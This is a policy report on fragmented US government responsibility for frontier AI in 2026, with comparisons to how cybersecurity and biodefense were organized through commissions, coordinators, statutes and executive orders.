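# Lessons for AI from fragmented US responsibility for cybersecurity and biodefense

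## How responsibility for a risk is divided in the US government

No single federal body in the United States is responsible for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Many departments and White House offices share responsibility for it. The government has had the same problem for decades with cybersecurity (protecting computer systems and networks from attack) and biodefense (preventing and containing dangerous outbreaks, whether they begin in nature, in a laboratory accident or with an attacker).

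Presidents and Congress have tried many remedies for fragmented responsibility in cybersecurity and biodefense: commissions of inquiry, coordinators appointed by the president, national strategies overseen by a committee of departments, White House offices established by law, mergers of scattered units, binding orders from one agency to others, and written divisions of roles. Several of these are being considered again for AI. How well they worked before depended mostly on organization, so this section first describes the parts of the government.

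### Departments, agencies and the president's own offices

The president heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws that Congress passes. According to the White House's *The Executive Branch*, the branch employs more than 4 million people, including the armed forces, and its 15 departments run the government day to day. A Cabinet member, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, leads each department.

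A federal department oversees agencies that operate somewhat independently. The Department of Defense contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence. The Department of Justice contains the FBI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the Centers for Disease Control, the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. Congress established the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and the department absorbed 22 existing agencies. Since 2018 it has also contained the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency.

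Suppose criminals abroad shut down a hospital's computers. The FBI investigates the crime, CISA helps the hospital recover its network, HHS focuses on the patients, and the NSA may know something about the attackers. Each agency is doing its proper job, but none can tell the others what to do, and only the president has authority over all four.

Presidents have therefore built up a staff of their own. Franklin Roosevelt created the Executive Office of the President in 1939, and it now includes the National Security Council staff and the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's spending requests. Most of its senior advisers don't need Senate confirmation, though the budget director does. Presidents created some of its offices, and Congress created others. *The Executive Office of the President* (Relyea, 2008) traces several dozen of them and concludes that an office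 lasts largely as long as the president finds it useful. It also quotes Theodore Sorensen, a former presidential aide, who joked that some presidents use the Executive Office to prepare people for higher posts and others use it to sideline them.

### What a law can do and what an order can do

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each chamber pass over the president's veto. Only another statute can repeal it. Congress uses statutes to create agencies, give them duties and fund them. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a Congressional Research Service legal guide for members of Congress, explains that an agency has only the powers Congress has given it. So if a statute assigns a duty to a bureau in one department, the president cannot move that duty to another department. The Justice Department's own Office of Legal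 Counsel accepts this limit.

A president also cannot abolish an agency that a statute established, although there is little case law on this. In 1973 Richard Nixon asked Congress for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty office, and its head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal court in Washington stopped him because Congress had not voted to end the office, which survived only until 1975. When the Congressional Research Service published its guide in May 2025, this limit was under some strain because the Trump administration was trying to move some powers of the US Agency for International Development to the State Department.

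Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit reorganization plans, which for most of that time took effect unless one or both chambers objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017) counts more than 100 such plans, including the one that created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of congressional veto unconstitutional, and the authority lapsed at the end of 1984. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both asked for it back but did not get it. Merging units from different departments now generally takes an ordinary act of Congress.

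An executive order is a written directive that the president issues alone. The Constitution does not mention such orders. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A draft usually goes to the budget office, which circulates it among the agencies concerned, then to Justice Department lawyers and finally to the president. Skipping those steps has no legal consequence. A later president can revoke the order just as easily, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power. On Inauguration Day in 2021, Joe Biden used orders to reverse major policies of his predecessor, according to the Congressional Research Service.

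An order can still reassign a good deal of work. When Congress has given a function to the president personally, the president may delegate it to the head of a department or agency, or to another official there whose post requires Senate confirmation, and may take it back at any time. The law allowing this does not cover ordinary White House advisers. The Congressional Research Service notes that funds stay where Congress put them unless Congress has also allowed a transfer. A president can therefore give an agency a new task quickly but may be unable to move money to pay for it.

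Laws have greater staying power but are hard to pass. Some evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, which tracks whether its recommendations on waste and divided programs are carried out. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) reports that agencies had fully carried out 74 percent of the 2,003 recommendations GAO had addressed to them since 2011. Congress had fully carried out 43 percent of the 145 suggestions addressed to it. Part of the gap may exist because GAO sends Congress the problems that agencies cannot fix alone.

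### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

GAO also supplies the standard vocabulary, in GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a manual for people who review federal programs. It has three terms:

- **Fragmentation** exists when more than one federal agency, or more than one organization inside an agency, works in "the same broad area of national need" and there are opportunities to improve the service.
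- **Overlap** exists when several agencies or programs have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or aim at similar beneficiaries.
- **Duplication** exists when two or more agencies or programs do the same things, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries.

GAO treats fragmentation and overlap as possible warnings of duplication. In 2025, for example, it found that 13 agencies had overlapping efforts against consumer scams, with no national strategy to connect them.

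The definitions do not cover why responsibility was divided or whether the division does harm, and GAO gives cases where it helps. Eight agencies regulated the safety of consumer products in 2014. Some infant carriers double as car seats, so both the highway safety agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate them, and each contributes expertise that the other lacks. Counts of programs depend on how a program is defined. GAO found 209 federal programs for science and mathematics education in 13 agencies in 2012, while a White House committee using a different definition found 252 in 11 agencies a year later. Counts of the offices that work on AI or pandemics deserve suspicion for the same reason.

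The comparison that follows uses GAO's definition of fragmentation with one added condition, that no one is answerable for the whole. Thirteen agencies pose a different problem when they have a leader who can settle their disputes.

### How a divided task goes wrong

The most obvious failure is a task that no agency is responsible for. Each agency assumes that another is responsible, or sees the task as marginal to its own mandate and does not act. For example, GAO found that neither the Coast Guard nor the Consumer Product Safety Commission was clearly responsible for some recreational boating equipment, so unsafe products might go unregulated.

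In other cases, two bodies both claim the same task. Their disputes delay decisions, and outsiders get conflicting answers. For example, Congress created a Special Trustee in 1994 to oversee reform of the funds that the Interior Department manages for Native Americans. In 1999, the secretary put a new deputy between the trustee and most of his staff, and the trustee resigned within days.

The third kind of harm occurs when whoever is assigned a task lacks the power or money to carry it out. It is harder to see from outside, because on paper someone is in charge. Roosevelt's Executive Council of 1933 brought 24 officials, including the entire Cabinet, to weekly meetings, but Relyea judges that it was weak because it had little staff and no power to coordinate the departments. Modern coordinators can have the same problem. The Congressional Research Service observes that a lack of control over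 budgets may limit such arrangements, and that Congress and the public often cannot tell what authority a White House "czar" has.

These problems need different remedies. If no one is responsible for a task, assigning it in writing may be enough. If agencies dispute who is responsible, someone needs the authority to settle the dispute and enforce the decision. If the responsible agency lacks the means to act, it needs money or legal authority, which usually have to come from Congress. A president who responds to an unassigned task by appointing a coordinator without a budget may find that the coordinator cannot do it.

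### Why cybersecurity and biodefense

Like cybersecurity and biodefense, frontier AI involves work that crosses departments. Cybersecurity involves at least Defense, Justice and Homeland Security. Biodefense involves departments ranging from HHS to Agriculture, whose inspection service deals with animal and plant disease. In 2026, GAO urged improvement in areas including military cyberspace operations and diagnostic testing for pandemic threats. In 2019, it advised the agencies that coordinate research on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to agree on who does what.

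In all three fields, the federal government also depends on outside organizations. Private companies build the frontier AI models and run most of the networks that an attacker would want to disrupt. In an outbreak, hospitals and state and local health departments do much of the work. HHS supports them through two programs, one for health departments and one for local health care systems. In February 2026, GAO reported that HHS had no formal mechanism to coordinate the two programs, such as written agreements, working groups or joint exercises. Mechanisms of that type existed before 2020 but evidently lapsed without anyone repealing them.

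The last shared feature is that the worst harm is rare and very large. Years may pass without a serious test, and until one comes, effective and ineffective arrangements can look the same. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans after a century without a comparable pandemic in the country. Harm on that scale from frontier AI is possible but has not happened, which is one reason to look at fields that have some history of it.

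A natural virus has no manufacturer, and hostile hackers are mostly beyond the reach of American regulators, so biodefense and cybersecurity have largely been about organizing a defense. By contrast, a small number of companies make frontier AI models, and some of the most important are in the United States, where the government could inspect the models or forbid their release. The cyber and biodefense record is therefore more useful for learning how to get departments to work together than how a regulator should treat a developer.

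### Four questions for every remedy

A remedy, here, is any change of organization that is meant to reduce fragmentation. The same four questions apply to each one:

1. Did it settle who decides?
2. Did it measurably change what agencies did?
3. Did it work in an emergency?
4. Did it survive a change of president?

These criteria are this report's own. No law or audit manual prescribes them, and another comparison might fairly add cost or civil liberties. The criterion on who decides requires a named person or body whose ruling the departments accepted in an actual dispute; a chart or a title is not enough. Measurable change includes money that moved, a security flaw that agencies fixed by a deadline, or an exercise that took place, but a new strategy document does not count by itself. Only real emergencies count. Survival means that the post still had an occupant, staff and some influence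 under the next president, since an office can exist in law with no one in it. The Congressional Research Service says only that a mechanism set by statute is "arguably" more durable than one that rests on an order, and the cyber and biodefense cases allow a limited test of that claim.

The answers support only cautious conclusions. Two fields are a small sample, and there is no control group, because nobody can observe the same government facing the same threats without the remedy. The fields are also not independent, since the same presidents and Congresses reorganized both, often after the same shocks, such as the attacks of 2001. Remedies tend to arrive just after a disaster, along with new money and attention, so the reorganization may have contributed little to any improvement that follows. Nobody can count the attacks and outbreaks that never happened. GAO concedes that many improvements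 are difficult to measure even in ordinary programs.

Failures are somewhat easier to interpret than successes. If a coordinator had the president's attention and new funding but still could not get departments to act, the problem was probably the post itself. Success under the same conditions could be due to the post, the funding or the attention.

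## Who is responsible for frontier AI in late 2026

Most of the current division of work on frontier AI dates from the first week of June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three days later he issued a companion for the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Neither document puts one official in charge. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI.

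The order is almost entirely about cybersecurity because it followed alarm in April over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

| Task | Who holds it | Basis | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Commerce Department, home of the testing center CAISSI | Voluntary agreements and the unpublished framework | None; developers can decline |
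| Deciding which models count as dangerous | Director of the NSA | June order | A designated model qualifies for early sharing, which is voluntary |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury, through a clearinghouse; CISA for civilian agencies | June order | None; CISA's directives bind agencies only |
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security, in Commerce | Export control law | Binding |
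| Intelligence on foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence | NSPM-11 | None |
| Protecting developers from theft | NSA, with the War and Energy departments and the intelligence director | NSPM-11 | Willing companies only |
| Coordination | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and a charter | None |

### What the June order assigns

Treasury leads on software flaws. The order gave it 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate participants' scans for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes go out first. Treasury must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House cyber policy office (ONCD).

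This is new work for Treasury, whose security role has traditionally covered banks and the rest of finance. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide from Horizon, a group that places technical experts in federal jobs, notes that the department had little involvement in AI policy six months earlier and that there was little public information on which of its offices would do the work. Treasury's role grew because of its secretary, Scott Bessent, who called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Because the department's lead depends on his interest, it may not last after he leaves.

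Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well an AI model can hack. They use it to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the wording gives the director only the decision on the threshold, but Horizon takes it to cover each model as well. Horizon's reading is probably how it works in practice, because someone has to apply the threshold.

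The designation has few consequences. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together so that, for example, infrastructure operators can strengthen their defenses early. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the government could see it well over a month before its public release. The order also rules out any mandatory license or government clearance for new models.

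An earlier draft went further. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but pulled out hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) told clients that the signed version was "scaled-back" and that a voluntary review window was a workable starting point.

Commerce has a much smaller role than its earlier work would suggest. Its testing center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already had agreements with the leading developers. Yet the order only requires the three lead agencies to consult Commerce, through NIST, as they design the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency. One reason to prefer that is that an intelligence agency publishes little and has its own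 uses for a model that can hack. The case for the NSA is that it has some of the government's best hackers.

CISA must issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies have to carry out on their own networks, to speed up defenses against AI-aided attacks. It must also help states and small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Horizon found CISA poorly equipped for this work, with its third acting director and about a third fewer staff than a year before.

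The order's only threat of punishment is against people who use AI to break into computers. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting them under existing laws.

### What the memorandum adds

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, who do not include the secretaries of Commerce or Health and Human Services. Most of the text concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but several clauses assign responsibilities that matter for frontier models generally.

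The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, is responsible for making foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. That covers foreign models and chips, how other countries use them, and foreign policies that could threaten the United States. The State Department must then work out how to share the findings with allies.

The NSA's AI Security Center, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence have 120 days to form partnerships with companies that want help protecting their models. One danger is distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper copy on a model's outputs. The help can include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint exercises in attacking the models, and better data center security.

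Energy has no task in the June order. Under the memorandum, it applies AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program, and helps plan secure computing facilities. Its laboratories have experience with classified evaluations and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Horizon considers them a plausible place to test models if the Commerce center shrinks. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also named Energy, the military and the intelligence agencies as possible places to evaluate the weapons risks of AI.

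The memorandum also sets up separate testing for AI systems that national security agencies use. The NSA and the intelligence director must write standard methods for this testing and submit them to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director before publication. Part of the division of labor may be secret, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex within 90 days.

### Contracts and export controls

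The government does have some binding power over AI companies, though little of it concerns the safety of models that Americans use.

The White House memorandum directs the agencies that run military and intelligence systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. The rule protects the government's own access to AI, but it gives no one the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and developers without federal contracts can ignore it.

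Export controls are the strongest legal power anyone has used on a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security in Commerce decides which sensitive goods and technologies may go abroad, and until 2026 its AI work had mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them. In June, within weeks of the order, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Horizon points out that neither June document mentions export controls. These controls regulate only who abroad may use a model, so a model could comply with every export rule and still be unsafe in the United States.

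### The testing framework

The 60 days for the voluntary framework ended on August 1. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final. The White House did not release the document, the tests or a starting date. On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the meeting was meant to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

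The secrecy then became a dispute itself. On September 9 ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. A day later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed "Very partly". ONCD has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

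Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as a way of deciding which models "can be released". That description goes beyond the June order, which forbids a licensing system. But outsiders cannot read the framework, so it is hard to be sure what "voluntary" means in it. A company that wants federal contracts or fears another export control might well hold back a model while officials are still reviewing it.

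The records dispute also suggests that ONCD has a larger role in the framework than the order gives it. The order lists the National Cyber Director only as an official to consult, but ONCD reportedly drafted much of the order, and it is the office answering for the framework's documents.

The Commerce Department runs the reviews, although the June order left it with a consulting role. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in early October that the government had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in this way. Horizon had noticed this shift starting in June, when Commerce became more central again within weeks of the order. How the Commerce reviews connect to the NSA's classified benchmark is not public.

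### The testing center: three names and a $10 million budget

The center at Commerce began under Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily promised to share details of their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

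The center evaluates AI abilities that bear on national security, including cyber and biological ones, and has tested foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let officials examine new models before release, an arrangement the center coordinates. The June order then appeared to shift the leading role to the NSA.

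In April the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its own institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. The center stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

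The most important recent change appears in the same report, in which two former officials said anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report does not identify the office or explain what the reporting involves, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Some critics see a loss of independence and fear that the White House could politicize judgments on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think a tiny unit in a large department gains from being close to the president, because more people will listen to it and it may get more money.

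The available evidence is inconclusive. The center went quiet before August, and the request to report to the White House seems to be more recent, so the new arrangement probably did not cause the silence. But it makes the silence more worrying, because if the center published its results, outsiders could at least notice when its conclusions began to shift. Any increase in funding would have to come from Congress, and the figure was still $10 million in November. The center could well end up with more influence and less freedom.

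An informal arrangement is also hard to audit. If Trump had assigned the center to a White House office in writing, Congress or GAO could have asked what the office was doing with it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord on safety. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members announced that day included Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press article.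 Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

Accounts differ on who leads the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Clayton and Ferguson as its heads, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists all four officials, and Curi calls Kupor a co-chair. The press also calls Clayton the new AI czar, the title Sacks used to have. None of the six people mentioned comes from Commerce, which runs the model reviews, or from Health and Human Services.

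Stan notes that the Force has no statutory authority. Clayton has legal powers over the intelligence agencies but not over Treasury, Commerce or CISA, where his influence depends on Trump and Wiles.

The Force is temporary, at least on paper. It has 120 days to analyze and report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the deadline is about February 1, 2027. But *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start to the adoption of the Force's charter on October 15, which would move the deadline to about February 12.

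It also has to put the September accord into practice with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under the supervision of a government agency. American stockbrokers have long worked under one, and Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. It works for securities partly because a regulator with legal powers backs it, and AI has no such regulator yet. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord.

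Kupor argues that outside audits and direct reporting to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. This is partly right, since directors who ignore a written warning can face lawsuits from investors. But securities law protects investors, and a model can also do great harm to people who own no shares.

The members disagree about how much oversight there should be. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles are among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Michael, like Sacks, who is outside the Force, is wary of anything that could slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor denied any split, saying there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win the AI race. Clayton is supposed to hold the group together, much as he does the intelligence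 agencies, though with the agencies he has a statute to rely on.

Sacks can still influence the result. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and the control and accountability of models. As of June, the council's members included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Both know the subject and have large financial interests that the report's conclusions could affect.

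The Force has produced little that the public can see. In a November statement to the Associated Press, the White House cited the Force's formal creation and the commissioned report as its achievements. On December 1, Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, was still writing about what the Force "has a chance to do", in an op-ed featured in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

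Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. That would leave the present arrangement largely in place. Whether it would help depends on whether anyone gets the power to settle disputes between the agencies.

### Tasks with two holders

Responsibilities overlap most obviously in testing. Commerce reviews the companies' models, three other agencies are responsible for a classified benchmark, and the NSA and the intelligence director write test methods for the government's own systems. This could work well, because GAO's definitions allow for overlap that does no harm, and the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly cooperates with the Commerce center on evaluations. But no public document explains whose view a developer should follow if Commerce judges a model safe to release and the NSA judges it dangerous.

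Responsibility for software fixes also overlaps. Treasury runs the new clearinghouse, while CISA already coordinates security guidance for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including finance. A water utility that learns of a serious flaw could reasonably turn to either.

AI companies have to deal with at least four sets of officials on security: the Commerce testers, Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA, and the NSA with its partners. NSPM-11 asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

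Several offices also share responsibility for coordination. ONCD is consulted on nearly every part of the June order. The science adviser and the budget office lead some of the work under the memorandum, and the national security adviser reviews several of the resulting documents. Clayton's Force has now joined them, with the announced role of coordinating the whole federal effort. There is no public example so far of it settling a dispute.

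### Tasks with no holder

The clearest gap is AI-related biological risk, the possibility that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The June order designates models by their cyber capability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a bioweapon would not be designated. NSPM-11 does not mention biological risk. The Commerce center has a mandate to test for it, but it has $10 million, an acting director and no power to act on what it finds, so it can hardly be responsible for the whole problem. The advisory council is studying biosecurity, but its study does not assign duties to anyone.

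How urgent this is depends on whether biology will soon have its own "Mythos moment." Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, expects that it will, but Horizon reports that many others are skeptical. If Ball is right, the government would have to organize its response during the event, with health agencies that had no part in either June document.

No agency is responsible for stopping an unsafe release either. This gap is a policy choice, because the June order rules out a licensing system. The reasoning, according to Kupor, is that fixed rules could have unintended consequences when knowledge is changing so quickly. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing against a power to halt one release in an emergency, which need not involve any fixed standard.

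Unless NSPM-11's classified annex assigns the job, no one is responsible for responding when an AI system itself causes an incident, whether through attack or malfunction. The published text defines "AI incident response" as covering everything from preparation to recovery, but the term appears nowhere else in it.

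## Commissions that found no one in charge

When no one in the government is clearly responsible for a danger, Congress or the president often appoints a commission to work out who should take charge. The federal government has set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A commission can interview experts, hold meetings and publish advice, but it can't give orders, and neither Congress nor the president has to follow its advice.

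In both biodefense and cybersecurity, commissions concluded that nobody was in charge and asked for a single leader at the White House. The cyber commission reported in March 2020, and Congress had created the position by January 1, 2021. The biodefense commission recommended in 2015 that the vice president do the job, but no law has given the vice president that duty.

### Biodefense warnings, 2008 to 2016

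A 2007 law that carried out recommendations from the 9/11 Commission started two inquiries into biological threats. It created a commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, and required GAO to study biosurveillance, the work of detecting outbreaks early and tracking their spread.

*World at Risk*, published by Graham and Talent's commission in December 2008, forecast that without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. They asked the president to name one principal White House adviser on the subject and asked Congress to reform its own oversight. Their January 2010 report card gave an F to the country's ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and another to congressional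 oversight. No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon by the end of 2013. That doesn't refute a forecast about odds, but it is easier to ignore a warning after its deadline has passed.

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2010) calls in its subtitle for "a National Strategy and a Designated Leader". GAO reviewed 12 departments, according to the trade publication Health Data Management. It found that agencies were short of skilled staff but had taken various steps to detect threats sooner. The government had plans for particular dangers such as pandemic flu, but it had no overall national strategy and no "focal point with the authority and resources" to direct the work as a whole.

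GAO wanted whoever was in charge to have authority and resources. It recommended that the Homeland Security Council, a White House committee of senior officials, establish a focal point to lead the writing of a biosurveillance strategy with clear roles, goals and performance measures. GAO separately suggested that the council consider a strategy for biodefense in general, but reported that nobody had written one as of February 2016.

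### The case for the vice president

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a private group, started work in 2014 under Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. In October 2015 it published *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*. The first of its 33 recommendations was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense.

The panel wanted the vice president to lead biodefense because of the office's rank. Biodefense runs through several departments whose secretaries are equals, so a leader inside one of them can't direct the others. An ordinary White House adviser can call the secretaries to a meeting but will struggle to overrule them. A vice president has direct access to the president and can act as the president's proxy. The panel also wanted the vice president to have a say over budgets, and it hoped that making the job a permanent part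 of the vice presidency would lead every administration to take biodefense seriously.

A good objection to putting the vice president in charge is that a vice president has almost no executive power except what the president delegates. Presidents differ a great deal in how much they delegate, so the job would depend on a personal relationship, much as an appointed coordinator's does. A vice president who cares about pandemics may also be succeeded by one who would rather work on trade. Donald Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the coronavirus task force in February 2020, but he did so by his own choice and in the middle of the emergency. The panel had wanted a standing duty that included preparation in years without an emergency.

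The panel later renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In 2021 it proposed an "Apollo Program" of research and technology against pandemics, and in 2024 it rewrote its blueprint. The new edition, the group's 14th report in ten years, has 36 recommendations broken down into 185 action items.

George (2023), the commission's executive director, told a House subcommittee that the government had acted on several of its recommendations, "most notably" the third, which called for a national biodefense strategy and led to the one published in 2018. Most of the others were "unaddressed or only partially addressed" when COVID-19 arrived.

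George argued that full implementation would have left the country much better prepared. The preface to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) goes further, saying that COVID-19 would not have been so deadly if the country had promptly carried out all 33 recommendations. George's claim is easier to accept, because no one can rerun the pandemic to test the stronger one, and the recommendation George singled out as a success was already in effect when the virus came.

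The commission attributes the limited progress to a pattern it calls "panic and neglect," in which money and attention pour in briefly after an outbreak, and then policymakers, funders and the public move on (quoted in Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*, 2024).

### How the Solarium Commission got into the defense bill

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defense act for fiscal 2019. The White House had abolished its cyber coordinator in 2018, and the commission argued for replacing that post with one established by law (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*).

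The commission's 14 members were an unusual mix of people who would later have to act on its advice: four sitting members of Congress, four from the executive branch and six from outside government. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired it. According to FDD, both attended every meeting, and some other members flew in weekly. Staff held more than 300 interviews and tested competing strategies in a tabletop exercise modeled on Eisenhower's. One task force leader said the recommendations had to be specific enough for people to disagree with them.

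Most important, the commission's staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations in the March 2020 report into more than 250 pages of draft legislation that a congressional office could use without changes.

The commission could also attach its proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy. Members of Congress add many other measures to it because it is nearly certain to become law. Representative Jim Langevin, a commissioner, chaired a subcommittee of the House committee that writes the bill, and King sat on that committee's Senate counterpart. Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director, had been the Senate committee's policy director. The pandemic also helped by disrupting ordinary lobbying. "People who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff," Montgomery said.

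FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020) lists 27 provisions in the resulting legislation, covering 25 of the 52 recommendations that needed action by Congress. The best known created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, with a Senate-confirmed head. Others gave CISA the power to hunt for intruders on federal networks and to subpoena information that identifies the owners of vulnerable systems.

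Of the 27 provisions on FDD's list, 15 order a study, a plan or a strategy, and one extends the life of the commission. Congress can easily grant a request for a report because it takes nothing away from anyone. The figure of 25 successes therefore overstates how much the law changed, although the cyber director's post and CISA's new powers were substantial.

### What became of the 82 recommendations

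When the commission closed, its staff carried on as CSC 2.0, a project at FDD that grades the government's progress every year. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) gives the following grades for the original 82 recommendations.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Limited progress | Significant barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
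| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The number of recommendations the government had implemented fell from 39 in 2024 to 29 by October 2025, the first large reversal since the counting began.

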